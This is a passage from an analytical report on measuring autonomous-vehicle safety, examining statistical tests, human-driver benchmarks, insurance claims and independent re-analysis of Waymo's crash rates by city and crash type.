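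Driving more miles does not remove bias in the benchmark. But the effect is so large that the expected number would have to be too high by a factor of more than six before the interval included equality with human drivers. Differences in weather, time of day or reporting could plausibly shift a benchmark by tens of per cent, but a sixfold error would need a much more unusual cause.

The serious-injury result still cannot replace the missing result on deaths. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so if both deaths up to March 2026 are in it, about two of its three crashes were fatal, compared with roughly one in ten for human drivers. With only three crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance. It could also mean that the crashes a careful automated car cannot avoid, such as those in which someone else hits it at high speed, are unusually deadly. In that case, deaths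 would fall by less than 95%.

### Testing against a margin

A significant difference shows only that the fleet's rate is lower than the human rate, possibly by a trivial amount. A regulator who wants evidence of a larger improvement can test against a margin, such as half the human rate. The fleet then passes if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of its rate to the human rate lies below 0.5.

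Waymo's record on serious injuries is enough to pass a test of "at least 85% safer", but it would fail a test of "at least 90% safer". The best estimate is 95% safer, but the interval extends to a ratio of 0.15, which corresponds to about 85% safer.

When events are rare, showing that a fleet is safer by a given margin takes many more miles. If the fleet must be safer by a fraction m, the rule of three becomes 3 / (λ_H × (1 − m)). For fatal crashes, the 136 million miles without a crash become 272 million for "at least 50% safer" and 680 million for "at least 80% safer".

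The margin can also favor the system. Kalra and Paddock note that society might accept autonomous cars that are at worst slightly more dangerous than human drivers, if it expected them to prove safer. Medical researchers call a test of this weaker standard a non-inferiority test, and it can take fewer miles. Waymo's two fatal crashes, against 4.9 expected, are just enough to show that its cars are less than 50% more dangerous than average drivers.

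Mandating a system requires a wider safety margin than permitting one. A city can reasonably permit a fleet that passes a non-inferiority test for deaths and has a good injury record, because it can withdraw the permit if later deaths suggest the fleet is less safe than human drivers. For a mandate, the system should be shown to be safer than the average driver, by a margin wide enough to allow for errors in the benchmark and to cover the gap between average and careful drivers. If careful drivers have half the average rate, the system must be at least 50% safer than average.

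The government should choose the margin before seeing the data. Otherwise it can simply pick the largest one that the fleet happens to pass.

### Repeated looks at growing data

If two fleets are equally safe, a test at the 95% confidence level will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, provided the analyst runs it once, at a mileage fixed beforehand. But fleet data grow every day, and each time the analyst repeats the test, there is another chance of a false alarm. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that the chance of at least one false alarm in either direction rises to about 14% with five equally spaced tests and about 19% with ten. An analyst who kept testing indefinitely would eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical fleets.

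Drug trials deal with this by fixing the number of looks at the data in advance and requiring much stronger evidence at the early ones. The early-stopped trials that Slotkin points to normally follow such rules.

A method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s suits crash data better, because it allows a look after every mile. The analyst chooses a rival hypothesis in advance, for instance that the fleet is 80% safer than people. After each mile they calculate how much more probable the record is under that hypothesis than under the human rate. If E is the number of crashes expected at the human rate and k the number observed, the ratio is

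0.2^k × e^(0.8E)

Each fatal crash multiplies the ratio by 0.2, and each crash-free mile raises it slightly. A fleet that is no safer than human drivers has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, no matter how long it is monitored. But the fleet would need to drive 170 million miles instead of 136 million if it had no fatal crashes, and 444 million instead of 352 million if it had three.

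On this test, Waymo's two fatal crashes by March 2026 give a ratio of about 2, far short of 20. Its three serious-injury crashes, against 58 expected, give a ratio of about a billion billion. Checking the data repeatedly therefore cannot explain the injury result, but it could easily change a conclusion about deaths reached just as the mileage passes the threshold.

Waymo publishes its benchmarks beforehand and tests an outcome only when a power analysis indicates that there are enough miles to detect a difference. This leaves it less room to pick a flattering moment to report results. It also breaks its results down by city and by 11 types of crash, and marks the statistically significant differences. With that many comparisons at the 5% level, a few will probably reach significance by chance, so a significant result for one city or crash type deserves less weight than the totals.

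### When the software changes

A fleet's crash rate can change whenever the company updates the software, but all these calculations assume it is constant. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes each software release as a discontinuous change in risk, unlike the slow drift in a human population. A record that pools all releases therefore gives an average crash rate for software that is mostly no longer in use.

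Waymo pools miles from different releases in most of its research. It argues that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, that splitting them by release would weaken the statistical tests, and that researchers on older safety technology routinely pool different manufacturers' products. It evaluates new releases through a separate process before they go on the road.

We can check some of this by comparing successive updates. By the end of December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles and reported 35 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected for human drivers, a reduction of 92%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 38. Six months and 100 million miles later, the total was still about 3, while the number expected for human drivers had risen to 58. The newer software therefore seems to have had no serious-injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers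 would have had about 20. By the rule of three, its rate over that period was at least 85% below the human rate. However, the data for the latest months are the most likely to be incomplete, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

A single release is harder to judge. Showing that its serious-injury rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles takes 14 million miles without a serious injury, which the present fleet can drive in less than four weeks. If a release were no safer than human drivers, a few serious crashes would therefore make that clear quickly. A smaller decline takes longer to rule out. Showing that a new release is no more than twice as dangerous as its predecessors, whose rate was 0.011 per million miles, takes about 135 million miles without a serious injury, or eight months of driving. If the company updates its software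 more often than that, it will replace each release before there is enough data to rule out such a decline.

Analysts can compromise between pooling all the data and starting afresh. Jang models the logarithm of the crash rate as the sum of a general level and effects for the city, the software version, and the combination of the two. The combination matters because software developed mainly on Phoenix's streets might do worse on San Francisco's denser ones. Each city's estimate mixes its own record with the group average, in proportions that depend on how much data the city has. With 648 crashes, most of them minor, over about 116 million miles in four cities, a city's own record received a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46, with the rest coming from the other cities.

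This kind of borrowing predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. But it assumes that the next version or city will resemble earlier ones, and a version with a serious software fault would not. A mandate would require people to use releases that nobody has written yet, so a government would need to keep testing the system and have a way to suspend the mandate, however good the past record.

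### Evidence from before the first mile

Engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. Regulators expect a passenger aircraft's flight-control system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the system for 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years, without such a failure to show that it meets this standard.

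Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could measure the reliability of life-critical software at that level by testing it. They also argued that engineers could not get around this problem by building several versions of a program and multiplying their small probabilities of failure. Multiplying works only if the versions fail independently, and proving independence at such low rates would take just as much testing.

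The test is easier for cars because human drivers fail far more often than the aircraft standard allows. At 25 miles per hour, 0.022 fatal involvements per million miles is about one in every 1.8 million hours, so the standard for cars is some 550 times less demanding. A large fleet can drive enough miles to show that it meets this standard. Nobody could show that cars meet an aviation-style standard for a fault that affects every car at once, because the whole fleet then counts as only one system under test.

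In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, showed how little can be predicted from a clean record. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over possible failure rates, and updates it with the data. If an assessor begins with no preference among rates and then sees n miles without a failure, the probability of another m miles without one is n/(n + m). When m equals n, that probability is one half. After 50 million miles without a fatal crash, such an assessor would have given Waymo even odds of another 50 million. The San Francisco death came the month after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied.

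Littlewood and Strigini concluded that very strong claims need strong evidence from before operation, such as knowledge of the design and how it was built. It is hard to turn such evidence into a prior without assuming the desired answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues, applies conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous cars. With this method, the assessor needs to specify much less than a full distribution. In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some low value ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement and updates it.

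Suppose the aim is to show that the fatal rate is below the human rate p. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst of the good rates, and the rest just above p, where a clean record is easiest to mistake for safety. After n miles without a fatal crash, the probability that the rate is below p is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

Suppose the human rate p is 0.022 per million miles and ε is a tenth of that. An assessor already 90% confident that the cars were ten times safer than people would need 38 million clean miles to reach 95% confidence that they are safer at all. An assessor who began at 50% would need 148 million, and one who began at 10% would need 259 million. Good prior evidence can replace about 100 million miles of driving. A doubtful assessor needs more miles than the rule of three requires.

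The guarantee no longer holds after a single death. The assessor's statement allows for a death rate of almost zero, and a death would be nearly impossible at that rate, so in the worst case it eliminates all the favourable belief. To restore a guarantee, the assessor must also state the lowest rate they consider credible, for example one that reflects fatal crashes no driver could avoid. Waymo's record includes two or three deaths, so any current calculation needs that extra judgement.

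It also matters who supplies the prior evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software into the simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. An assessor could reasonably raise θ based on such results, but would first have to know how well the simulator predicts real fatal crashes, and could fully establish that only with data from real fatal crashes.

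## Crash rates and insurance claims published by or with Waymo

Waymo also supplies most of the evidence from real roads. Its researchers select the crashes, build the human benchmarks and publish the comparison, and a different choice at one step can change the result by ten percentage points or more. The company publishes its data files, so we can follow the steps and see whether each choice raises or lowers the result.

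### From a crash report to a comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it must send to NHTSA and removes those that a human benchmark would not contain. It excludes crashes with a safety driver at the wheel, because nobody can separate that person's contribution from the system's. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo or the Waymo was legally parked, since police databases do not count untouched or parked cars as crashed vehicles. If a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide behind it, the comparison omits the crash, as it would if a human had been driving the Waymo.

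The researchers then sort the remaining crashes by outcome. The main categories are crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and crashes with a serious injury or a death. The injury categories are based on the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo. For the last category, Waymo requests the police report and includes the crash only if the officer recorded an incapacitating or fatal injury, because the figures for human drivers also depend on officers' judgements.

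In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) calculated human crash rates to compare with those of automated vehicles. They combined each county's police records with official traffic estimates, limiting both crashes and mileage to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Crash rates differ greatly by road type and county. In 2021, passenger vehicles in San Francisco were in 34% more police-reported crashes per mile on surface streets than on all roads together, and the city's rate of injury crashes was about three times the national rate.

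The next step raises the human rate of injury crashes by 47%, because people do not report an estimated 32% of these crashes to the police. This national estimate comes from a telephone survey and insurance records, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82% without any such correction, so the correction cannot explain most of the advantage.

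Waymo does not correct the serious-injury benchmark for missing police reports either. San Francisco's health department found no police report for 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants and 28% of the severely injured pedestrians in its hospital records, so the benchmark probably understates the human rate. But Waymo counts a serious injury only if there is a police report, so missing reports may lower its rate too.

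No correction is good enough for crashes with minor damage. Scanlon and colleagues tried two, which gave national rates of 9.4 and 21.0 crashed vehicles per million miles for crashes with any damage. Another team put recording equipment in a fleet of mostly ride-hailing cars in San Francisco and got a rate of 64.9. Waymo stopped comparing its cars with human drivers on these crashes in 2025, when NHTSA changed its reporting rules. No data on human drivers follow the new rule, which requires a company to report a crash with less than $1,000 in damage if its car hit another vehicle, but not if the other vehicle hit its car (Waymo, 2025).

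The last step adjusts for where in each county the cars drive, using a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024. It divides the county into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose a county's residents do 90% of their driving in suburbs, where there are 2 crashed vehicles per million miles, and 10% downtown, where there are 6. Their average rate is 2.4. For a fleet that splits its miles evenly between the two areas, the adjusted human benchmark is 4.0. If the fleet's own rate were 3, it would be 25% above the human rate before the adjustment and 25% below it afterward.

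### Why the units must match

As in the invented town, the benchmark has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American crashes involve 1.78 vehicles on average. If injury crashes have the same ratio, a benchmark that counted crashes would make Waymo's reduction look like about two thirds instead of 82%. Scanlon and colleagues found this error in six earlier publications, including Kalra and Paddock's, which used deaths per mile instead of vehicles in fatal crashes per mile. In 2021, fatal crashes in the United States killed 42,939 people but involved 61,332 vehicles, so the vehicle rate was 43% higher than the death rate. In each case the mistake makes human drivers look safer than they are.

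Counting injured people per mile causes a different problem, because the rate falls as a fleet grows even if its cars crash just as often. Cars in a larger fleet will more often collide with one another. Such a crash injures no more people than a crash with a car outside the fleet, but both cars' miles are in the denominator.

To prevent such mistakes, a group of academics, developers and insurers wrote the RAVE checklist (for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). It recommends that researchers match units, roads and severity, make their work reproducible, and report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, because miles per crash can mislead. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts it by only a quarter, though both add 250,000 miles. The checklist's first author, John Scanlon, works for Waymo, but it would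 be hard to object to these rules for that reason.

### Results from 7.1 million to 271.3 million miles

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, up to October 2023. The rate of vehicles in injury crashes was 0.41 per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85% that later papers cite as 80%. Over the full distance, that was about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 20. For crashes reported to the police, the reduction was 55%. For crashes with any damage, only three of the six comparisons showed a significant reduction.

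In 2025 the same group extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and crashes involving only one vehicle also fell significantly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check on this pattern that doesn't depend on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in every company's federal reports with the mix for human drivers. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes, and they do. This agreement could not result from an error in Waymo's mileage.

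The next table gives the results through June 2026. The rates are crashed vehicles per million miles, and the last three columns compare Waymo with human drivers.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Any injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −77% | −90% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −84% | −94% |
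| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −77% | −100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | −90% | −100% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | −92% | −100% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −82% | −95% |

The overall reduction in serious-injury crashes is well supported, with an interval from 85% to 99%, but some of the city figures are not. Human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over Waymo's miles in Atlanta and fewer than four in Austin, so a count of zero in either city could easily be luck.

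Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 to 6.71, so most of the variation in the percentage reductions comes from the human benchmark. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%.

Human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes at 3.4 times the rate of those in Phoenix, but airbag crashes at only 1.5 times the rate, so more dangerous streets may not be the whole explanation for San Francisco's high injury rate. Pedestrians and cyclists, who are more common in San Francisco, can be injured without an airbag deploying, which would explain part of the gap between the two ratios. Differences in how the cities record minor injuries could also explain some of it. The airbag figures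 depend less on how injuries are recorded, and they show that Waymo's crash rate is at least 77% lower than the human rate in every city.

### Where the gain is small

The reductions vary much more by crash type than by city. The table shows the number of injury crashes over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
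| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment is only 41%. A car that keeps to the speed limit and constantly monitors the road can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it. Unexpected braking by an automated car could also make such crashes more likely. Waymo's totals include collisions with its stopped cars, so the 48% already includes any such effect.

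The airbag data fit this explanation. Crashes in which the Waymo's own airbags deployed are 95% less frequent than the human benchmark, while crashes in which any vehicle's airbags deployed are 82% less frequent. In a front-to-rear crash, the airbags usually deploy in the car behind, so the 95% figure is a poor measure of the danger to everyone on the road.

Head-on crashes are the other weak spot. Waymo's cars were in 9 with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected of human drivers, a difference too small to be statistically significant. These crashes are rare, but Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found that collisions with oncoming vehicles make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported ones. They warn that a system's record in minor crashes may not predict its record in severe ones, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes may be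 a poor guide to how many lives a government mandate would save.

### Liability claims

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on whether the police wrote a report. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies of third-party liability claims, which people make for damage or injury they blame on the insured driver. Waymo (2023) announced the first, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no claims for bodily injury. The second, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, extended the record to 25.3 million miles.

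They used two benchmarks. One covers human drivers in general, matched to Waymo's operating areas by ZIP code, and draws on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. The other covers only cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking and similar aids. Human Progress quotes the claim counts from the announcement, and Waymo (2024) gives the comparison with newer cars.

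| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected of all human drivers | Compared with all drivers | Compared with drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | −88% | −86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | −92% | −90% |

The counts are small. If we treat the expected numbers as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for bodily injury. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared, and more could have been filed later, since people sometimes file long after a crash.

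Claims have advantages over police records. Insurers handle them under established rules and hear of many crashes that the police do not. Claims also come closer to measuring responsibility. If someone drives into the back of a waiting Waymo, the claim will normally go against that driver, so the comparison leaves out many of the crashes in which Waymo improves least on human drivers. That probably helps to explain why the reductions are larger than 82%. Because claims come closer to measuring responsibility, they are also especially relevant to Sparrow and Howard's argument, which concerns the danger that drivers impose on other people.

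But people make insurance claims for different reasons. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for reasons other than responsibility. People may settle minor damage with a neighbour in cash but file a claim when a company's car hits them, which would make Waymo look worse. However, Waymo has video of every crash and may defeat claims that an ordinary driver's insurer would simply pay, which would make it look better.

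The human mileage is also less certain than in the crash studies. Insurers rarely measure how far their customers drive, so the researchers estimated it, and they assigned each car to its home ZIP code even if its owner commuted elsewhere. They included freeway driving, which lowers the human rate per mile and so makes Waymo compare less favorably.

Claims are also far rarer than federal crash reports. Waymo had 0.4 claims per million miles, against 5.6 crash reports per million miles in the data that Jang used, although the two rates cover different periods. One reason for the gap is that many reported contacts are very slight. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

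### Night driving, weather and freeways

Waymo's main comparison adjusts for place but not for time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people do 1.5% of their driving between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo's share is about four times as large. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used traffic data from the company Inrix to build benchmarks for different times of the day and week. They found that between midnight and 4 a.m., human drivers crashed at 2 to 4.8 times their average rate on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends.

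They then compared these benchmarks with Waymo's record over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. After adjusting for both time and place, they found that Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer serious crashes (interval 78% to 100%). The injury reduction is the same as in the main comparison, which did not adjust for time of day, so that omission does not seem to explain Waymo's advantage.

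In the study, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than the adjusted benchmark predicts, and 189 of those were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when more drivers are drunk or tired. In the daytime, Waymo still had significantly fewer crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. For serious injuries, the only significant reductions were between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m. With more miles, the reduction in serious injuries may well become significant in the daytime too, but for now the evidence is weaker for ordinary commuters, whom a ban would also stop from driving, than the 95% total suggests.

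Weather probably biases the comparison slightly in Waymo's favour. At the time of the 7.1-million-mile study, the service did not run in thick fog, heavy rain or blowing sand, but the benchmark includes human drivers' crashes in those conditions. The effect should be small in cities as dry as Phoenix.

The benchmark also mixes old and new cars, while Waymo's fleet has modern crash protection, which may reduce some injuries to bruises that go unreported. The insurance study suggests that this has only a modest effect. Its figures imply that drivers of newer cars would have had about 20 bodily injury claims, ten times Waymo's count, where all drivers would have had 26. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured, but their airbags deploy with or without a passenger, and the airbag results are similar.

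Comparing a fleet's freeway miles with a surface-street benchmark would make the fleet look safer than it is, because human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways. Waymo says it has driven only limited freeway miles and compares surface streets alone. Even if a tenth of the 271.3 million miles had been on freeways as safe as those in Phoenix, where human drivers have a rate of 0.7 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, the reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

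The surface-street result provides little evidence about freeways, because intersection collisions account for 46% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided, and freeways have no intersections. Scanlon and colleagues published the first separate freeway benchmarks in 2025 and found that they differ greatly between cities. Atlanta's freeway injury-crash rate is nearly 3.5 times Phoenix's.

Human risk varies even more across the country. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Waymo therefore rightly advises against using a national average as the benchmark for its cities. But a government cannot apply Waymo's percentages to a whole country, because of the same variation. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 62% below the national rate of 1.78 vehicles in injury crashes per million surface-street miles. That figure does not predict the nationwide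 reduction either, because Waymo's cars might crash less on quieter streets, as people do.

### Which human driver?

Waymo's comparison with all local drivers measures its effect on current road safety, but people who ask whether an automated car drives well enough often want it compared with a narrower group, such as sober adults who are paying attention.

Waymo simulates a driver of that kind, which it calls NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), and checks whether its software avoids collisions at least as well. Turning this model into a crash rate is hard without data on sober drivers' mileage. But in 2021 the transport researcher Noah Goodall used a study that had fitted thousands of private cars with sensors to estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at about two thirds of the average rate.

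If that ratio held for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.5, and Waymo's rate would still be 73% lower. For serious crashes, the number expected from human drivers would fall from 58 to about 39, still far above Waymo's 3. The "model driver" is an average over many people, though, and some of them will do better than that average.

Waymo's fleet has injury crashes at 18% of the average human rate, so a person would need a rate below that to be safer than a Waymo. The careful drivers in the invented country described earlier had a quarter of the average rate, so they would be less safe. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure rises to 26%, and those drivers would be about as safe as a Waymo. The correction hardly matters when deciding whether to permit driverless cars, but it could determine whether mandating them would endanger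 the safest drivers.

Robotaxis most directly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers. These drivers also work at similar hours and in similar places, so using them as the benchmark would remove several of its problems. Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses Uber drivers in San Francisco, at a time when Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles from its pilot there. Scanlon and colleagues object that California's ride-hailing companies follow no common rule about which crashes to report and do not record how severe the crashes were. A company that omits minor crashes will look safer than one that reports every contact. Better data on professional drivers would help a city decide whether to license robotaxis, but a ban on human driving would mostly affect private motorists.

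None of these comparisons establishes how safe is safe enough, and Waymo does not use them to decide that. Its researchers wrote in 2023 that a crash rate below that of the driving population does not by itself show that a system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo makes that judgement in its safety case, before it releases software, and uses the crash record as a later check. Advocates who cite the 95% reduction as sufficient grounds for a mandate therefore give the crash record more weight than Waymo does.

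### How far to trust a company's own figures

Everyone who wrote the benchmark and crash-rate papers works for Waymo, which profits if regulators and passengers believe the results. That is a reason to check the work rather than dismiss it, and much of it can be checked. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage by city and by map cell, the federal report number of every crash, and the category Waymo gave it. The data on human drivers are also public, except for the insurance claims. The peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the main papers, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, as saying that the methods reflect significant attention to making the comparison fair.

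Outsiders still have to trust Waymo on some points. They cannot measure its miles or watch the videos its staff use to see whether an airbag deployed in a third vehicle. Referees usually check a paper's reasoning but not a company's driving logs. Federal penalties for failing to report a crash reduce the risk of missing cases somewhat, but no equivalent rule covers mileage.

Waymo's record of corrections is mildly reassuring. In October 2024 its researchers began reading the case files by hand to find injuries of unknown severity, a change that could only raise Waymo's count. Waymo also disclosed in its release notes that one data file had wrongly marked eight injury crashes as having no injury, although the published rates were correct.

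The company's choice of which results to display deserves more caution. In June 2025 it removed police-reported crashes from its main page, though the figures remained available for download. Its stated reason was sound, since some Californian police forces send the state few or none of their reports on crashes without injuries. But the 2023 study had found a reduction of only 55% in police-reported crashes, while the outcomes still on the page all show reductions of more than 80%. Readers interested in more ordinary crashes now need other researchers' work, such as the insurance institute's estimate of 68%.

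## Independent re-analysis of the federal crash reports

The insurance institute's figure of 68% comes from the same federal crash reports that Waymo uses, but Teoh and colleagues, rather than Waymo, decided which crashes to count. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and selected those serious enough to compare with police records. They still relied on Waymo for its mileage and the wording of its crash descriptions, and two of the team's three members had helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. Their study is therefore a good check on Waymo's choice of which crashes to count, but a weaker check on its data.

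### The reasonable-person test

The researchers began with 1,692 records. Many were duplicates, because companies update their reports and two firms may have to report the same crash, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm touching a car. They also dropped two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 crashes.

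For each crash, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of them had to agree on how to code each crash, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every maybe as a yes, which makes the automated cars look worse. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver, over almost 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

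The interval covers chance but not judgement, and judgement matters much more here:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 372 in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Coded yes or maybe | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Coded yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

An early paper, *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017), made a comparison like the one in the first row. It found that automated test cars drove 42,017 miles between accidents, while conventional cars drove about 500,000. The test cars looked twelve times as dangerous, but California required companies to report accidents with any amount of damage and did not require this of human drivers.

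Teoh and colleagues checked their coding against signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had coded yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, so the coding reflects how serious the crashes were. The percentages don't clearly support their inference that they probably counted too many crashes rather than too few. About 92 of the 577 crashes they coded no had signs of police involvement, while only about 71 of the crashes they counted had none. If they had gone by police involvement alone, their total would have been about 13% higher. Waymo's reduction would then have been about 64%, assuming that its driverless crashes followed the same pattern.

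In the re-analysis, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% below the human rate, with an interval from 68% to 89%. This estimate is based on 14 crashes and excludes seven with no recorded injury severity. Waymo's rate would still be 72% lower if all seven were counted as injury crashes and none of the human crashes with unrecorded severity were.

The coders may have slightly favored the automated cars when they removed injury crashes that they judged would not have reached the police. Across all companies, they removed 34 of the 75 crashes with a minor, moderate or serious injury, or 45%, while NHTSA estimates that 32% of such crashes go unreported for human drivers. If the coders had removed only 32%, Waymo's reduction would be about 77%.

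Waymo told Streetsblog SF (2026) that the study confirmed the company's own peer-reviewed analyses. The study does confirm that Waymo's cars crash less often, and its injury result is close to Waymo's figure of 82%. The Streetsblog article calls the human standard far too low, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not by itself make a system "safe".

### Results by city

The 68% combines four very different results. The intervals in this table treat the human rates as exact.

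| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 1.9 | +4% | −87% to +274% |

The Austin result is almost meaningless, since one fewer crash would have turned it into a reduction of about half. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, where human drivers have more reportable crashes per mile than in the other three areas. Arizona also requires a police report for damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which raises the count of human crashes there.

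Combining the cities does not seem to have distorted the total. Teoh and colleagues divided all human crashes by all human miles, which gives Los Angeles and Phoenix similar weight although Waymo drove far more in Phoenix. Weighting each city by Waymo's mileage instead gives a reduction of 67%.

The 35% reduction in San Francisco is weak evidence that Waymo does worse there, because California's police data miss many crashes without injuries. The study's data show signs of this underreporting. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the human-driven vehicles in recorded crashes were in crashes that hurt someone, compared with 41% in Austin, which has the same $1,000 reporting threshold. If San Francisco's true share were also 41%, its human crash rate would be about 3.1 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 50% lower than the human rate.

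The study found no gain for cyclists. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 2.5 for human drivers. The uncertainty interval runs from 62% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the result does not contradict the 86% reduction in cyclist injury crashes that Waymo reports across five times the distance. But nobody outside the company has yet confirmed that reduction.

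### Two human injury rates for San Francisco

The insurance institute and Waymo differ most over how often human drivers in San Francisco are in injury crashes. The institute's rate is 1.27 vehicles per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Both figures exclude freeways and count vehicles rather than crashes.

One known difference is Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Removing it from all four cities shows how unusual San Francisco is.

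| Area | IIHS human injury rate | Waymo's benchmark without the correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.21 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 4.56 | 6.71 |

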